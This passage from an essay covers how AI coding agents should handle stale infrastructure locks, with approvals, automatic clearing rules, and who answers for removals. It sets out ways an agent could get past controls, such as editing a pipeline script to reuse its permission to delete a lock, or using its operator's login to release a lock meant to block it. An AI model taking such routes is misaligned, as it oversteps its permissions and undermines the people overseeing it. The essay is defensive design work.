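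| Removal service | Delete one named lock after an approval | Act without an approval, write to the state |
| Payments engineer | Repair the state, restart the pipeline | Approve the removal of a lock |

On S3, the broker and the pipeline can both delete any lock file, so two of these limits hold only because neither program contains a command for clearing another holder's lock. If the agent could edit the pipeline's script and run it without review, the agent could add that command and use the pipeline's permission to delete the lock. The shop therefore needs a person to review every change to either program's code.

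HCP Terraform could enforce more of this if the broker and the pipeline had the Write role, which does not allow force-unlock, and only the removal service had admin permission.

A company can build all of this in stages. A team with an unlocking workflow like the Ministry of Justice's could start by adding an approver and a check that the machine is gone, which would prevent the most damaging mistakes.

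### Careless approvals and slow nights

The low refusal rate among Anthropic's paid testers suggests that people often approve requests without reading them, and the operations engineer could do the same. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals turn into "click-through theater". Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to give up eventually and choose "allow all".

How carefully someone can review requests depends heavily on how many arrive. A coding agent may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, mostly for harmless commands. Suppose the broker applies 200 changes a day and one in 100 meets a lock that doesn't clear by itself within half an hour. The operations engineer then gets two requests a day and has time to investigate both. The removal service also refuses to delete a lock while the machine exists, so a careless approval alone can't clear a live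 run's lock.

Bui also recommends reducing fatigue by saving a user's "always allow" choices so that the agent doesn't ask again in the next session. That makes sense for running tests but would be a mistake for an override, because evidence that one run has ended doesn't apply to the next lock.

The procedure also slows down repairs at night, and engineers will look for shortcuts if their company ignores the harm that waiting does during an outage. The company can let the on-call engineer approve removals alone, so she doesn't have to wake a second person. The agent can save her time by collecting the job's address, its latest output and the machine's ID before it files the request. She would still confirm the important facts at the source, but she wouldn't have to search for them.

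Splitting a large state file into smaller ones also helps, because a stale lock then blocks fewer changes. In the example, the invoice storage has little to do with payments, and if it had its own state file, the agent would never have encountered the lock. If the removal service is down, the engineer can use a break-glass account. The agent should have no access to that account, and using it should trigger an alert.

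### Locks that a program may clear

A third objection is that many stale locks are harmless and a script can clear them faster than a person. This is true of some, and sending those to a person wastes her attention. But a safe rule requires proof that the run has ended, and a lock's age doesn't prove that.

The clearest case is a lock that the agent's own run left behind. HashiCorp's advice on force-unlock makes the same exception for a user's own lock. The broker could clear such a lock without asking anyone if all of these conditions hold:

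- The lock's ID matches one that the broker recorded when it started the run.
- The cloud provider confirms that the machine behind the run no longer exists.
- The run's credentials have expired, or the broker has revoked them.
- The next run starts with a new plan.
- The broker logs the removal and notifies the person who assigned the task.

The ID matters because a username alone doesn't identify the session that holds a lock. If five agent sessions share an account, their lock records may all show the same user, and an agent could mistake another session's live lock for its own. The broker, not the agent, applies the rule because an agent can be wrong about whether its run has ended.

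A lost connection, a missed status report or a "cancelled" label doesn't satisfy the second condition. In those cases, the broker should try to delete the machine. If it can't confirm the deletion, it should ask a person. It should also ask a person when it has already cleared one lock for the same task, because repeated crashes probably mean something else is wrong.

The new plan is necessary because Amazon may still be finishing work that the dead run requested. If the plan shows unexpected resources, the broker should stop before applying anything.

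A similar rule could work in Kubernetes. Once a maintenance program finished its work on a node it had closed, it could reopen that node, and an admission policy could reject attempts to reopen any other. GitHub's branch rules don't suit automatic clearing, because a failing test has no lock holder that could have died. When a test fails, an agent should fix the code or leave the decision to a person.

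### A lock against the agent

Sometimes a person sets a lock specifically to keep an agent away. Suppose an engineer locks a workspace so that the agent doesn't change anything while she repairs the state file by hand, then goes to lunch with the repair half done.

The engineer's laptop is closed and her lock is two hours old, but neither fact shows whether she has finished the repair. No machine can show that, so an automatic rule can't work here. The agent is also a poor judge of whether the lock is still needed, because the lock is blocking its task. The prompts for OpenDev and Claude Code both include a warning that unfamiliar files or settings may be the user's unfinished work. That is good advice, but the engineer set the lock because she didn't want to depend on the agent's judgment.

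If an agent uses its operator's login, a lock set from that account gives the operator little protection. The agent's requests come from the account that set the lock, so the service allows a normal release and the agent doesn't need an override. In Subversion, the token for a locked file is in the user's working copy, where an agent on the same machine can use it. The agent needs its own identity before a lock can protect the operator. OSHA's preference for one person, one lock and one key follows the same reasoning.

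Only the engineer should normally release such a lock. If she is unreachable and the work is urgent, her supervisor can follow the procedure for an absent worker. Another person first examines the half-finished repair, and the engineer is told about the removal before she continues. An expiry time would be dangerous because the agent could start work in the middle of her repair. A reminder after a few hours is safer and still catches a lock she has forgotten.

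### Who answers for a removal

Under the US lockout rule, the employer is responsible for removing an absent worker's padlock. A company can't pass that responsibility to an agent, because it can't discipline the agent and the agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence. The company answers to its customers in any case, so the practical question is which employee is responsible for each decision.

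In the shop's procedure, the operations engineer is responsible for the checks and the approval, and the person who assigned the agent its task is responsible for the purpose of the request. If the broker clears a lock automatically, no one has approved that particular removal, so whoever approved the rule is responsible. Salomon and colleagues suggest that any accepted security risk have a named owner and a review date, which would suit an automatic rule too. Without them, the rule can remain in force after the system it was written for is gone, and nobody will know who should change it.

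The removal record should name the agent session, the person it was working for, and the approver. It should also include the lock record, the evidence that the run had ended, and the time when the lock's owner learned of the removal. An entry that says only "Approved by operations" would not be enough, because a reviewer couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at the machine.

It would be unfair to blame the engineer for a bad removal she couldn't have prevented. To prevent one, she needs access to the logs, the authority to refuse, and enough time to check. If her manager expects her to approve every request within a minute, the manager shares the blame for what she misses. Similarly, if an agent clears a live lock with an administrator's token, investigators should ask who let the agent have that token, as well as who wrote the prompt.
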